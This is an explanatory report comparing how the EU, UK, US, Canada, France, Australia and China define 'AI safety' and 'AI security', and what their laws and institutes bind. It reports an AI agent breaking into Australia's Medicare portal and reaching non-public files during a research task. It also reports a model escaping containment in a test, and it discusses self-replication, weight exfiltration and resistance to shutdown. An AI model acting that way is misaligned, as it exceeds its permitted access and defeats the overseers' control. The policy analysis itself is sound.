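# What governments mean by "AI safety" and "AI security"

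## What the two phrases can mean, and how to read a policy document for them

Governments use the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" for strategies, agencies and government-funded research meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, but they disagree on what each term covers. Some use "AI safety" to mean preventing people from losing control of advanced systems, others to mean preventing biased decisions, lost jobs and false information, and some to mean all of these. "AI security" can mean keeping hackers out of AI software, or it can mean national security. Some languages have a single word for safety and security, so the two phrases are the same in those languages.

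The practical question is whether a definition changes how a government spends its money and assigns its staff. This matters most for dangers that come from AI systems themselves, rather than from the people who use or attack them, because those dangers are the easiest for a definition to exclude from an agency's work.

### Accident and attack

Engineers distinguished safety from security long before the terms were applied to AI. Safety means protection against unintended harm, and security means protection against deliberate harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use an example from computer networking to show why the two need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the checksum and compares it with hers. This detects errors caused by noise, but Eve, an eavesdropper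 who can alter the message, could do identical damage undetected by attaching a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

Safety and security engineers also estimate risk differently. With enough data, a safety engineer can estimate the probability of an accident. But Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if it would occur by chance only once in a million runs. Security engineers therefore plan for the worst case.

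Lin and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They define AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. For example, a medical model has a safety problem if it misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, and a security problem if an attacker has added false examples to its training data to skew its diagnoses.

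Qi and colleagues draw the line slightly differently, mainly by what is being protected. Safety work protects the world from the system, and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. The two tests usually agree, but they can differ on misuse, so a government can move misuse from one label to the other and still use both terms correctly. Suppose a chatbot writes convincing bank letters for a fraudster. The harm is deliberate, so it counts as a security problem under the test of intent. Lin and colleagues do list deliberate misuse among security threats, though their formal definition of AI security, which refers to attacks on data, algorithms or operations, does not obviously cover this case. Under Qi and colleagues' test it counts as a safety problem, because nobody attacked the chatbot, which worked as built, and the victims are outside it.

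AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, cause a worse problem because they can do things that security engineers expect only from people. In June 2026 an agent from the American company OpenAI got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government said the agent hacked the portal and reached non-public files as well as public ones (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Officials said this happened during a health research task (Health Tech World, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*). On that account, the break-in was a by-product of an ordinary assignment, which makes it a safety failure. It was also a security incident for whoever runs the portal, because an outsider had reached files it had no right to see. The government ordered an urgent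 review, and Sandle (2026), in *Australia's Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents*, treats the incident as a problem of both AI governance and cybersecurity monitoring.

"AI security" is the one phrase that may not fit the Medicare case. Lin and colleagues propose defining it as the protection of AI systems, and several official definitions do the same. Here, however, the AI system intruded into a web portal. A government's policy could cover AI security thoroughly in that sense and still not address this event.

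### Proposals for a cleaner vocabulary

Lin and colleagues want to reserve "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for intentional harm. They object to broader usage, such as in the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which counts malicious use as a safety matter. They argue that a strict split would, among other benefits, let funding agencies and foundations direct money more precisely. That is plausible, but they do not test it.

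Separating safety from security also has drawbacks. Nuclear power is the usual precedent, and Qi and colleagues note that nuclear safety and nuclear security grew so far apart in treaties, law and information sharing that the International Atomic Energy Agency has suggested the two communities work together more. Qi and colleagues would let people define the words as they like, provided that any plan for managing AI risk names both sets of goals explicitly. They worry that academics will call for "AI safety" rules and silently include protection against attackers, while lawmakers used to the narrower engineering sense will write rules about accidents only. Protection against attackers would then be left out without anyone having decided to drop it. A policy on "AI security" could leave out accidents in the same way.

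The most recent call for clearer terms, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), comes from people who work on security. It draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what their field should do next. A standard taxonomy ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The paper supports one partly because some people use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from cyberattack, while others use it to mean the implications of advanced AI for national security. It suggests a regularly updated glossary, surveys of how people use the terms, and a search through existing AI laws for ambiguous wording. It also warns against standardizing too early, because some disputes over words are real disagreements about what matters, which a glossary will not settle.

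Their own working definition of security is broad. It covers protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), using AI for cyber defence, and containing AI agents that may turn malicious, so it counts work on loss of control as security. Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a separate Chinese term for AI security.

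No government has to follow any of this advice, so readers of policy texts need a way to sort risks that does not depend on the words "safety" and "security".

### Sorting risks by where the harm starts

Four categories cover most of what governments put under the two phrases.

- Risk from the system itself is harm that arises from what an AI system does without anyone intending it. The misread X-ray belongs here.
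- Misuse is harm done by people who use a working system for a bad purpose, like the fraudster with the bank letters.
- An attack on the system is deliberate interference with it. Someone steals a company's model weights, or corrupts the training data.
- Deployment harm arises from how institutions and societies use AI. A firm installs software that does its job well, and the clerks who used to do that job are out of work.

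Risk from the system itself should be split into two further kinds. The first is ordinary failure and bias, as in the X-ray example or a hiring model that marks down women because its training data was biased against them. The second is loss of control, where AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop them. A government can address one without the other, as Britain did in 2023 when it convened the first international summit on AI safety. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) paper set two priorities, misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's domestic policy. A reader who treated "risk from the system" as a single item would record it as covered and miss the omission of bias. A government could also make the opposite choice, for example with a law on biased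 hiring software that does not cover agents that evade shutdown.

The categories overlap, and the lines between them are not always clear. A hiring model that errs against women is a case of bias, but an employer who uses an accurate model to screen out people likely to fall ill is causing deployment harm. Jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, is an attack on the system, but people usually do it to misuse the model. The Medicare break-in clearly counts as risk from the system itself. Whether it also counts as loss of control depends on how easily someone could have stopped the agent, had anyone been watching.

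Official bodies have used much the same divisions. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for the world's first AI safety institute, lists four areas for early testing: capabilities that help malicious actors, impacts on society, the strength of a system's safeguards and security, and loss of control. The main difference is that the British list puts biased outputs under impacts on society.

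### What a document can bind

The same sentence has different legal force in a strategy and in a statute. A national strategy sets out aims but puts no duty on companies, and a later government can ignore it. A statute can put duties on companies and agencies that courts or regulators can enforce, and normally only a legislature can undo it. Treaties between states differ from declarations in the same way. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) lists more than a dozen international and regional initiatives on AI and identifies the Council of Europe's 2024 convention as the first legally binding treaty on the subject.

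An agency's charter determines which tasks and subjects fall within its remit and which do not. AI safety institutes, whatever their current names, are state-backed bodies that test or study advanced AI. They typically evaluate models, do research and share their findings with governments, companies and academics. Under its charter, the British institute "is not a regulator", its tests are not pass-or-fail, and it takes no responsibility for whether a company releases a model. So even a very broad definition of AI safety in that charter does not oblige developers to do anything. The institute's name is even weaker evidence of its remit. It has called itself the AI Security Institute since 2025, but the mission now on its official page is to help governments understand the dangers of advanced AI scientifically, and the wording includes neither "safety" nor "security".

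Ministerial statements are the least binding, but they can show how the people in charge interpret a charter. One written statement to the UK Parliament warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors, and called the Security Institute critical to dealing with them. This is useful evidence of intention, though the statement commits no money.

Budget lines commit money, but usually for a year at a time and often under a heading too general to show which risk the money will address. Promises of money come with conditions. The 2023 British charter offered to keep the institute's annual funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the institute showed that it still needed that much.

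American presidents also use a hybrid form, the memorandum, which orders agencies to do particular things by particular dates. In October 2024 the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave such orders on AI. The orders depended on Congress providing the funds and created no rights that anyone could enforce in court. Less than twenty months later another president rescinded the 2024 memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which has the same two limits.

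### Four questions for any text

1. What causes the harm: the system, a user, an attacker, or the way an institution uses AI?
2. Who or what gets protection: the public, the state, the armed forces, or the AI system?
3. Does the text require intent, exclude it, or ignore it?
4. What does the state undertake to do?

The British summit paper of 2023, for example, acknowledges that AI safety has no agreed definition but describes it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". It adds that these harms may be deliberate or accidental, and may affect anyone from a single person to the whole world.

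The definition places no limit on cause, so all four categories fit. It covers harm to everybody. Intent is irrelevant, so the engineering distinction between deliberate and accidental harm disappears, and a thief and a software fault can both cause "safety" problems. On the fourth question, the definition commits the state to nothing, because "prevention and mitigation" names an activity without saying who will carry it out. A few paragraphs later, the paper limits the summit to misuse and loss of control, and that passage, not the definition, decided what delegates would discuss. When a definition and a statement of scope disagree, the scope is usually the better guide to what will happen.

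The two American memoranda show the reverse, where a term disappears but some of its content stays. In 2024 the White House defined "AI safety" as reducing harm to individuals and society from causes ranging from malicious use to accidents and "unintended behavior", and "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage. The 2026 memorandum defines AI security similarly, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, but does not define AI safety. A reader who searched it only for "AI safety" might conclude that the government had lost interest in what AI systems do unprompted.

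The four questions give a more mixed picture. In the newer text, the White House defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and "steerability" as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. It tells agencies to prioritize research on both. The text therefore still covers risk from the system itself, whether or not anyone intends harm, and it commits the state to act, subject to funding. The answer to the second question has changed most. The 2024 definition covered harm to individuals and society in general, whereas the 2026 research order is about AI that national security agencies use, and ties control of it to "mission requirements", including constitutional protections.

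### Do definitions steer, or only label?

One would expect definitions to direct resources. A definition goes into an agency's remit, which determines which projects staff may propose and which grant applications are eligible. After a few years, the state knows a great deal about some risks and little about others. Qi and colleagues give an example. The US National Science Foundation ran a grant programme on safe learning-enabled systems that excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", so a proposal on adversarial attacks was ineligible if it counted as security rather than safety.

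The opposing view is that definitions only label choices governments make for other reasons, such as a change of ruling party, pressure from industry, or an alarming incident. In February 2025, when Britain had just renamed its institute, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported both views. A narrow reading of safety might leave out bias, but the new names might also change little about regulation. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, thought that what governments had done up to then was "largely ineffective anyway". If he was right, there was little effective policy for a new name to change.

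If definitions shape an agency's work, its projects, hiring and grants should shift to match a new definition some time after it is adopted, and agencies with similar budgets but different definitions should end up studying different risks. If definitions only label the work, it should continue through a change of name, or change before the name does. But a new government often replaces the wording, the leadership and the budget within the same few months, so a later shift in the work is consistent with either explanation.

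Even the science foundation's exclusion clause determined only which office would fund research on defences against adversarial attacks on AI, not whether the United States would fund it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was already funding such work through its own programme.

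## Definitions in the European Union, Canada and Australia

Of the governments compared here, only the European Union has a general law on AI in force. Its duties are based on two ideas of danger. The first comes from the law on lifts, toys and medical devices, where safety means that a product does not injure anyone. The second concerns the most capable general-purpose models and includes loss of control. France, Canada and Australia have set up state institutes with looser remits. Australia began rewriting its plans in autumn 2026, after learning of the break-in at the Medicare portal.

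### Safety as a property of products

Under EU product-safety law, legislators set essential requirements for a class of goods. The manufacturer checks its design against them, usually by following technical standards. For riskier goods, an outside laboratory called a notified body also checks. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark and can sell the product anywhere in the Union. National market surveillance authorities can later order it withdrawn from sale.

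The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), extends this routine to software. A system can count as "high-risk" because it is part of a product that already needs an outside check, or because it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, marking exams or border control. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy, defend against attack, and design the systems so that people can oversee them, including by halting them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

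Older product law mostly protects health, safety and property. The EU's AI Act adds fundamental rights, so a hiring program that marks down women needs much the same paperwork as AI in a lift. Because the Act lists fundamental rights separately from safety, the EU regulates biased hiring without calling it a safety problem, and anyone who searched the Act only for "safety" would underestimate what it covers.

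The most important term in the product half of the Act is "safety component". It means a part that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An example is software that keeps a lift's doors open while someone stands between them. In July 2026 the EU amended the definition through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the Act. A part now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. According to the preamble, the provider determines that purpose. Features meant solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance do not qualify.

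The second half of the definition remains, so a convenience feature whose failure could crush someone's hand should still count, whatever its maker intended. This narrows what looks like a large loophole, but it is uncertain how far authorities will let the new sentence affect their reading of the old one.

In the same preamble, EU legislators list the risks "inherent to AI systems" that the high-risk rules address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, opacity, and vulnerability to attack by third parties. Engineers would class the last as a security problem, but a product regulator treats it as another defect, because a system that outsiders can easily corrupt is a bad product. To the regulator, the cause of the harm and the attacker's intent matter less than whether the provider met its obligations.

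### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act uses separate terms for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. "Systemic risk" is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

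A provider of such a model has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The definition of systemic risk covers harm to the public at large, whether or not anyone intended it. It does not mention loss of control, but the preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" alongside deliberate misuse, as well as models that copy themselves or train other models. Because a preamble only guides interpretation, a company that ignored loss of control would break the law only if the European Commission, and ultimately the EU's court, accepted that its model posed that risk.

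The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to new goals as possible sources. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that providers must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible AI organisation, places the four in the Code's Appendix 1.4, separate from a general list of risk types that providers must also check.

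The assessment comes before major decisions, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. The provider identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether the level of risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process. The security measures mainly guard against the theft of model weights, including by insiders. These insiders include the model itself, which might copy its own weights out. The Code therefore treats containing a model as a security task and assessing whether it might escape control as a safety task.

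The Code, the most detailed European text on loss of control, is voluntary. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs call it one way of complying with the Act's duties on the most advanced models. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but is still bound by those duties. In the Omnibus, the European Union states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that has passed an official assessment of its adequacy. The Omnibus also removed the Code's simplest route to becoming law by deleting the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. Under the 2024 text, that approval would have given the code general validity across the Union.

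Another gap is that the chapter applies to providers of models, while an agent is a system, meaning a model plus tools, permissions and a task. The Omnibus narrows this gap somewhat by giving the EU's AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own group's models, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines. One supervisor would therefore oversee both a developer's model and its agent. But most of the Act's duties on systems apply only to high-risk ones, and an agent researching public spending on medicines would not obviously be high-risk.

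### Which European duties bind first

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. The EU said it postponed those duties because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to apply them were late.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged for existing bans; new ones cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material |
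| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk purposes, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The main high-risk rules no longer cover industrial machinery. Instead, the Commission must add comparable requirements to the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

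The rules that reflect the newer meaning therefore took effect first. Frontier developers must already assess systemic risk, while makers of hiring programs do not yet have to include a stop button. The high-risk rules apply later because they depend on standards that were not ready, whereas model providers had a finished Code to work from. The order does not show that the EU is more concerned about loss of control than about bias.

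### France and Canada

The French words *sûreté* and *sécurité* do not correspond consistently to "safety" and "security". In French nuclear law, *sûreté* means preventing accidents, while *sécurité* covers *sûreté*, radiation protection and defence against malicious acts. But in aviation, *sûreté* means stopping hijackers and bombs, and *sécurité* means preventing crashes. The French text of the AI Act uses *sécurité* for "safety", so a safety component is a *composant de sécurité*.

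The name of France's institute, INESIA, includes "évaluation" and "sécurité". English translations usually give the second word as "security", but the name alone doesn't show whether the government meant safety or security. The founding announcement of January 2025 is clearer, giving the institute three tasks: analysing systemic risks in the field of national security, supporting the implementation of AI regulation, and evaluating the performance and reliability of models. INESIA coordinates the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory and a government team of experts on digital platforms, but is not itself a new legal body. The prime minister's defence and national security secretariat steers it together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate.

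INESIA's reliability task covers ordinary failure. Loss of control could come under the national security task, but the announcement does not list it, and a model that escaped its operators' control without threatening the state would not fit well under that task. INESIA's tasks place no duties on companies; in France, those duties come from the EU Act.

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and its official French name uses *sécurité* for "safety". The institute was founded to improve understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways of reducing them. One stream of its work funds researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In the other, the National Research Council runs projects on government priorities, including cybersecurity. The institute has therefore done security work under a safety label from the beginning. Its aims are broad enough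 to include loss of control, but they don't require developers to do anything about it.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have created legal obligations. As introduced, the bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. It dealt with biased output separately. The definition of harm was close to the European idea of product safety and poorly suited to dangers to society as a whole. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. In June the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The Canadian AI Safety Institute kept its name and aims that year, so the shift was in the minister's emphasis.

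### Australia before the breach became public

Ministers announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton) gives the institute's purpose as evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on potential risks. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released an internal plan under freedom of information law. The plan's objective is almost the same, to monitor, test and share information on "emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms".

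The objective doesn't specify a cause of harm or mention intent, so it covers all four categories of risk. It also gives the institute no power over companies. *Keep Australians safe*, a part of the national AI plan by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, leaves each agency responsible for AI harms in its own field. The institute advises regulators, including on whether AI companies comply with Australian law and with legal standards of fairness and transparency. The government also set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI with that plan.

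Other official texts from the period use "safe" mostly for deployment harm. In its response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) put the heading "Keep Australians safe" above a passage on people's rights and their confidence in adopting AI. In July 2026 six ministers published priorities for "AI consumer safety". *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reports five of these priorities: a duty of care on AI companies, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer law on matters such as surveillance pricing, and rules for automated decisions by federal agencies. The ministers said the list was not exhaustive. When they published it, the government did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal in June.

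Australian government security advice concentrated on defending networks. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warns that frontier AI worsens the danger from known software flaws and outdated systems, creating a "vulnerability storm". Australia also took part in joint tests with other countries that, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, assessed AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats.

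The term "systemic risks" can also cause confusion. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* page, which summarises the expert review, sorts harms into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks. Its example of a systemic risk is disruption to the labour market. The EU Act addresses loss of control through its provisions on systemic risk. The expert review classes loss of control as a malfunction, but the Australian page's example of a malfunction is misleading information.

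### What changed after September 2026

*Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of the break-in. According to OpenAI, the agent was on a test run about public spending on medicines when it reached aggregate health statistics and file names, and the company had no indication that it reached patients' personal details. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

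The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that federal incident procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure how novel the event was, so agencies across government did not consider its wider implications early. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra. The review does not blame a definition, but one would expect procedures built around an attacker to fail in this way when there was no attacker.

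Official wording has since changed. The review warns that advanced systems will probably go on behaving in ways "difficult to predict, monitor and control". It recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound "AI safety reporting", which would include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour is conduct that departs from what a system's developers or users intended. Under this recommendation, a break-in that nobody planned, which a narrow definition of AI security leaves out, would count as a safety matter. The national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, usually deals with hackers, but it now also gives advice on AI systems that misbehave unprompted, in its alert *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*.

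On 10 November Albanese announced legislation to set safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. The main duties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), are to let independent evaluators test models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, which would make an advisory body part of an enforcement system.

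The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. As described, the offence depends on the company's precautions, so prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

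None of this is law yet. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but several are only to "consider" or "explore" something, and according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), new laws were expected to start in 2027. The order of events suggests that an alarming incident prompted the change in Australian policy, and that the vocabulary changed afterwards. The institute's charter was already broad enough to cover a misbehaving agent, but the institute had no power to make a developer submit to tests or report what had gone wrong.

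### Where loss of control is binding

Only the EU AI Act now imposes a duty that covers loss of control. The duty uses the general term "systemic risk", and loss of control is mentioned specifically only in the Act's non-binding preamble and a voluntary Code. From December 2027, the Act's stop-button rule will apply to high-risk systems such as hiring software, but not to frontier models as such.

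Australia's review and cyber alert discuss the problem but do not oblige any developer to act. A statutory duty to report misaligned behaviour would create such an obligation, if Parliament passes one. The founding objective of Australia's institute, the three French tasks and Canada's stated aims do not mention loss of control, though each is broad enough to include it. The definition of harm in Canada's lapsed bill was the narrowest, since it counted only injuries and losses to individuals.

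## China: one word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a Chinese policy on AI *anquan* can cover accidents, hackers, crime and threats to the state without classifying each as one or the other. That choice arises only when the text is translated into English. Readers can therefore learn little from the word about how China treats loss of control, and more from the lists of risks, the tests that companies must pass and the bodies that do the testing.

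### One title, two translations

In September 2024 China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee, published a document whose title literally means "artificial intelligence *anquan* governance framework". The official English version is called *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (TC260, 2024), although the "security" in the committee's own name is also *anquan*. The State Council's English-language website, gov.cn, described the same document as a contribution to the "security governance of AI". In China Daily, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) uses the "safety" title for the second edition, but the page links to an older story about a "security governance framework".

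English readers who see "safety governance" will probably expect tests of powerful models, like those Britain's institute runs. "Security governance" suggests hackers, spies or control of information. The Chinese text is the same in both cases and covers all of these subjects, so someone sorting countries by the English titles of their policies could put China in either the safety group or the security group.

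Chinese readers usually get the meaning of *anquan* from the neighbouring words. *Guojia anquan* is national security, *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity, and *anquan shengchan* is safety at work. "AI *anquan*" has no settled meaning, and officials use it for different things. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His main worry was national security. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports Chen's warning that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

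Two months later President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes the official Chinese account that the two countries should "prevent the security risks of AI" and keep it "always under human control". The second phrase refers to loss of control, which few English readers would expect "security risks" to include.

### Three editions of the Framework

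In the 2024 edition, TC260 divides AI risks into inherent risks, which arise from models, data and AI systems, and risks that come from applying the technology. Some of the inherent risks are unintended faults, such as opaque reasoning, bias and false output. But the committee also counts actions by outsiders as inherent risks, including theft of model parameters, poisoning of training data and foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips.

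The application risks fall into four groups: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical. They range from office staff pasting secrets into a chatbot to weapons making and "cognitive warfare", meaning propaganda and interference in other countries' affairs.

Loss of control comes last in the ethical group, straight after a paragraph on how AI may change traditional views of employment, fertility and education. TC260 warns that future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, "attempting to seize control from humans". This placement is odd because such harm would come from the system rather than from how people apply it.

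TC260 pairs each risk with technical countermeasures, and the one for uncontrollable AI is also a poor match. It is that systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have effective emergency controls. Such controls would help a power company shut down a failing system, but would do little about a model that copied itself out of its developer's computers. In the English text, the phrase "loss of control" appears in a different passage, on self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where it describes a malfunction after improper use or an outside attack.

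The second edition followed in September 2025. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, describes it as keeping the overall structure but classifying risks more finely and adding principles for grading them. The grade depends on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. The committee also added a third class, "derivative" risks, for AI's wider effects on jobs, society and ethics, and moved loss of control and the other ethical risks there.

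The loss-of-control scenario became more specific. According to The Straits Times, TC260 now described a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The committee also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. An expert commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that guides the committee's work on the Framework, later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) took the new edition as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

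TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released in September 2026, keeps the three classes and the principle and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. In the preface, the committee writes that AI has begun to show self-accelerating progress through "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control.

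Loss of control has been on the list since 2024, although Thorbecke writes that this third edition "explicitly adds" it. The risk has become more prominent with each edition, and the committee now raises it on the first page.

None of the three editions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says in an interview republished as 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the Framework is guidance rather than mandatory law, but that regulators can still measure companies against it. Companies in China depend on regulators' goodwill, so they may follow guidance that no court would enforce.

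### What companies have to pass

The main binding rules on chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their services must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power, endangers national security or harms social stability. The rules also prohibit discrimination and require providers to respect privacy and intellectual property. Before launching a service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people, a provider must complete an *anquan* assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities.

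In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document explaining how to do the assessment, which later became the basis for a national standard. Some English translations of its title use "safety" and others use "security". The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of core socialist values, and the others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

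To test for these risks, a provider writes at least 2,000 questions and checks the model's answers to a sample of them. At least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. A separate set contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from that set.

The same document includes a sentence on long-term risks, which asks providers to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. But the committee set no questions or pass mark for these risks, so a company could meet every numerical target without finding out whether its model resists shutdown.

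A second and possibly more important gap is that the Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company develops and uses only internally. The *anquan* assessment would therefore come too late if a model got out of control during training or internal use. The EU's voluntary Code calls for an assessment before any large training run.

In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that under these guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The regulators list "operational loss of control" as a risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The guidelines would clearly cover an agent that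 broke into a health portal during routine research, whereas the 2023 rules deal mainly with what a model writes.

### An association in place of a state laboratory

China has no single state body that corresponds to Britain's AI Security Institute. The nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

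The translation of the name also changes the emphasis. In Chinese, it is a "research network" for AI "development and *anquan*". The English version puts safety first and leaves out "research".

The association's stated purpose is to bring Chinese expertise together and to represent China in discussions with AI safety institutes abroad. China had signed the joint declaration at Britain's 2023 summit but had no obvious body to send to technical meetings between institutes. The association became that body, so the government didn't have to create an agency or choose between rival institutions.

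Britain's institute has its own staff, budget and test programme, and ministers can tell it what to work on. The Chinese association relies on its members, which had their own laboratories and priorities before it existed. Some of them study loss of control. According to Thorbecke, a Shanghai AI safety lab with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). It found that the basic building blocks of losing human control were already appearing and could be measured.

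A network can draw on a wider range of expertise than one laboratory and is less vulnerable to a change of minister. However, a foreign government that wants to know whether China has tested a particular model has no single office to ask, and the association can't require developers to hand over their models. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around its containment controls in a test environment run by the British institute.

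### Two texts from November 2026

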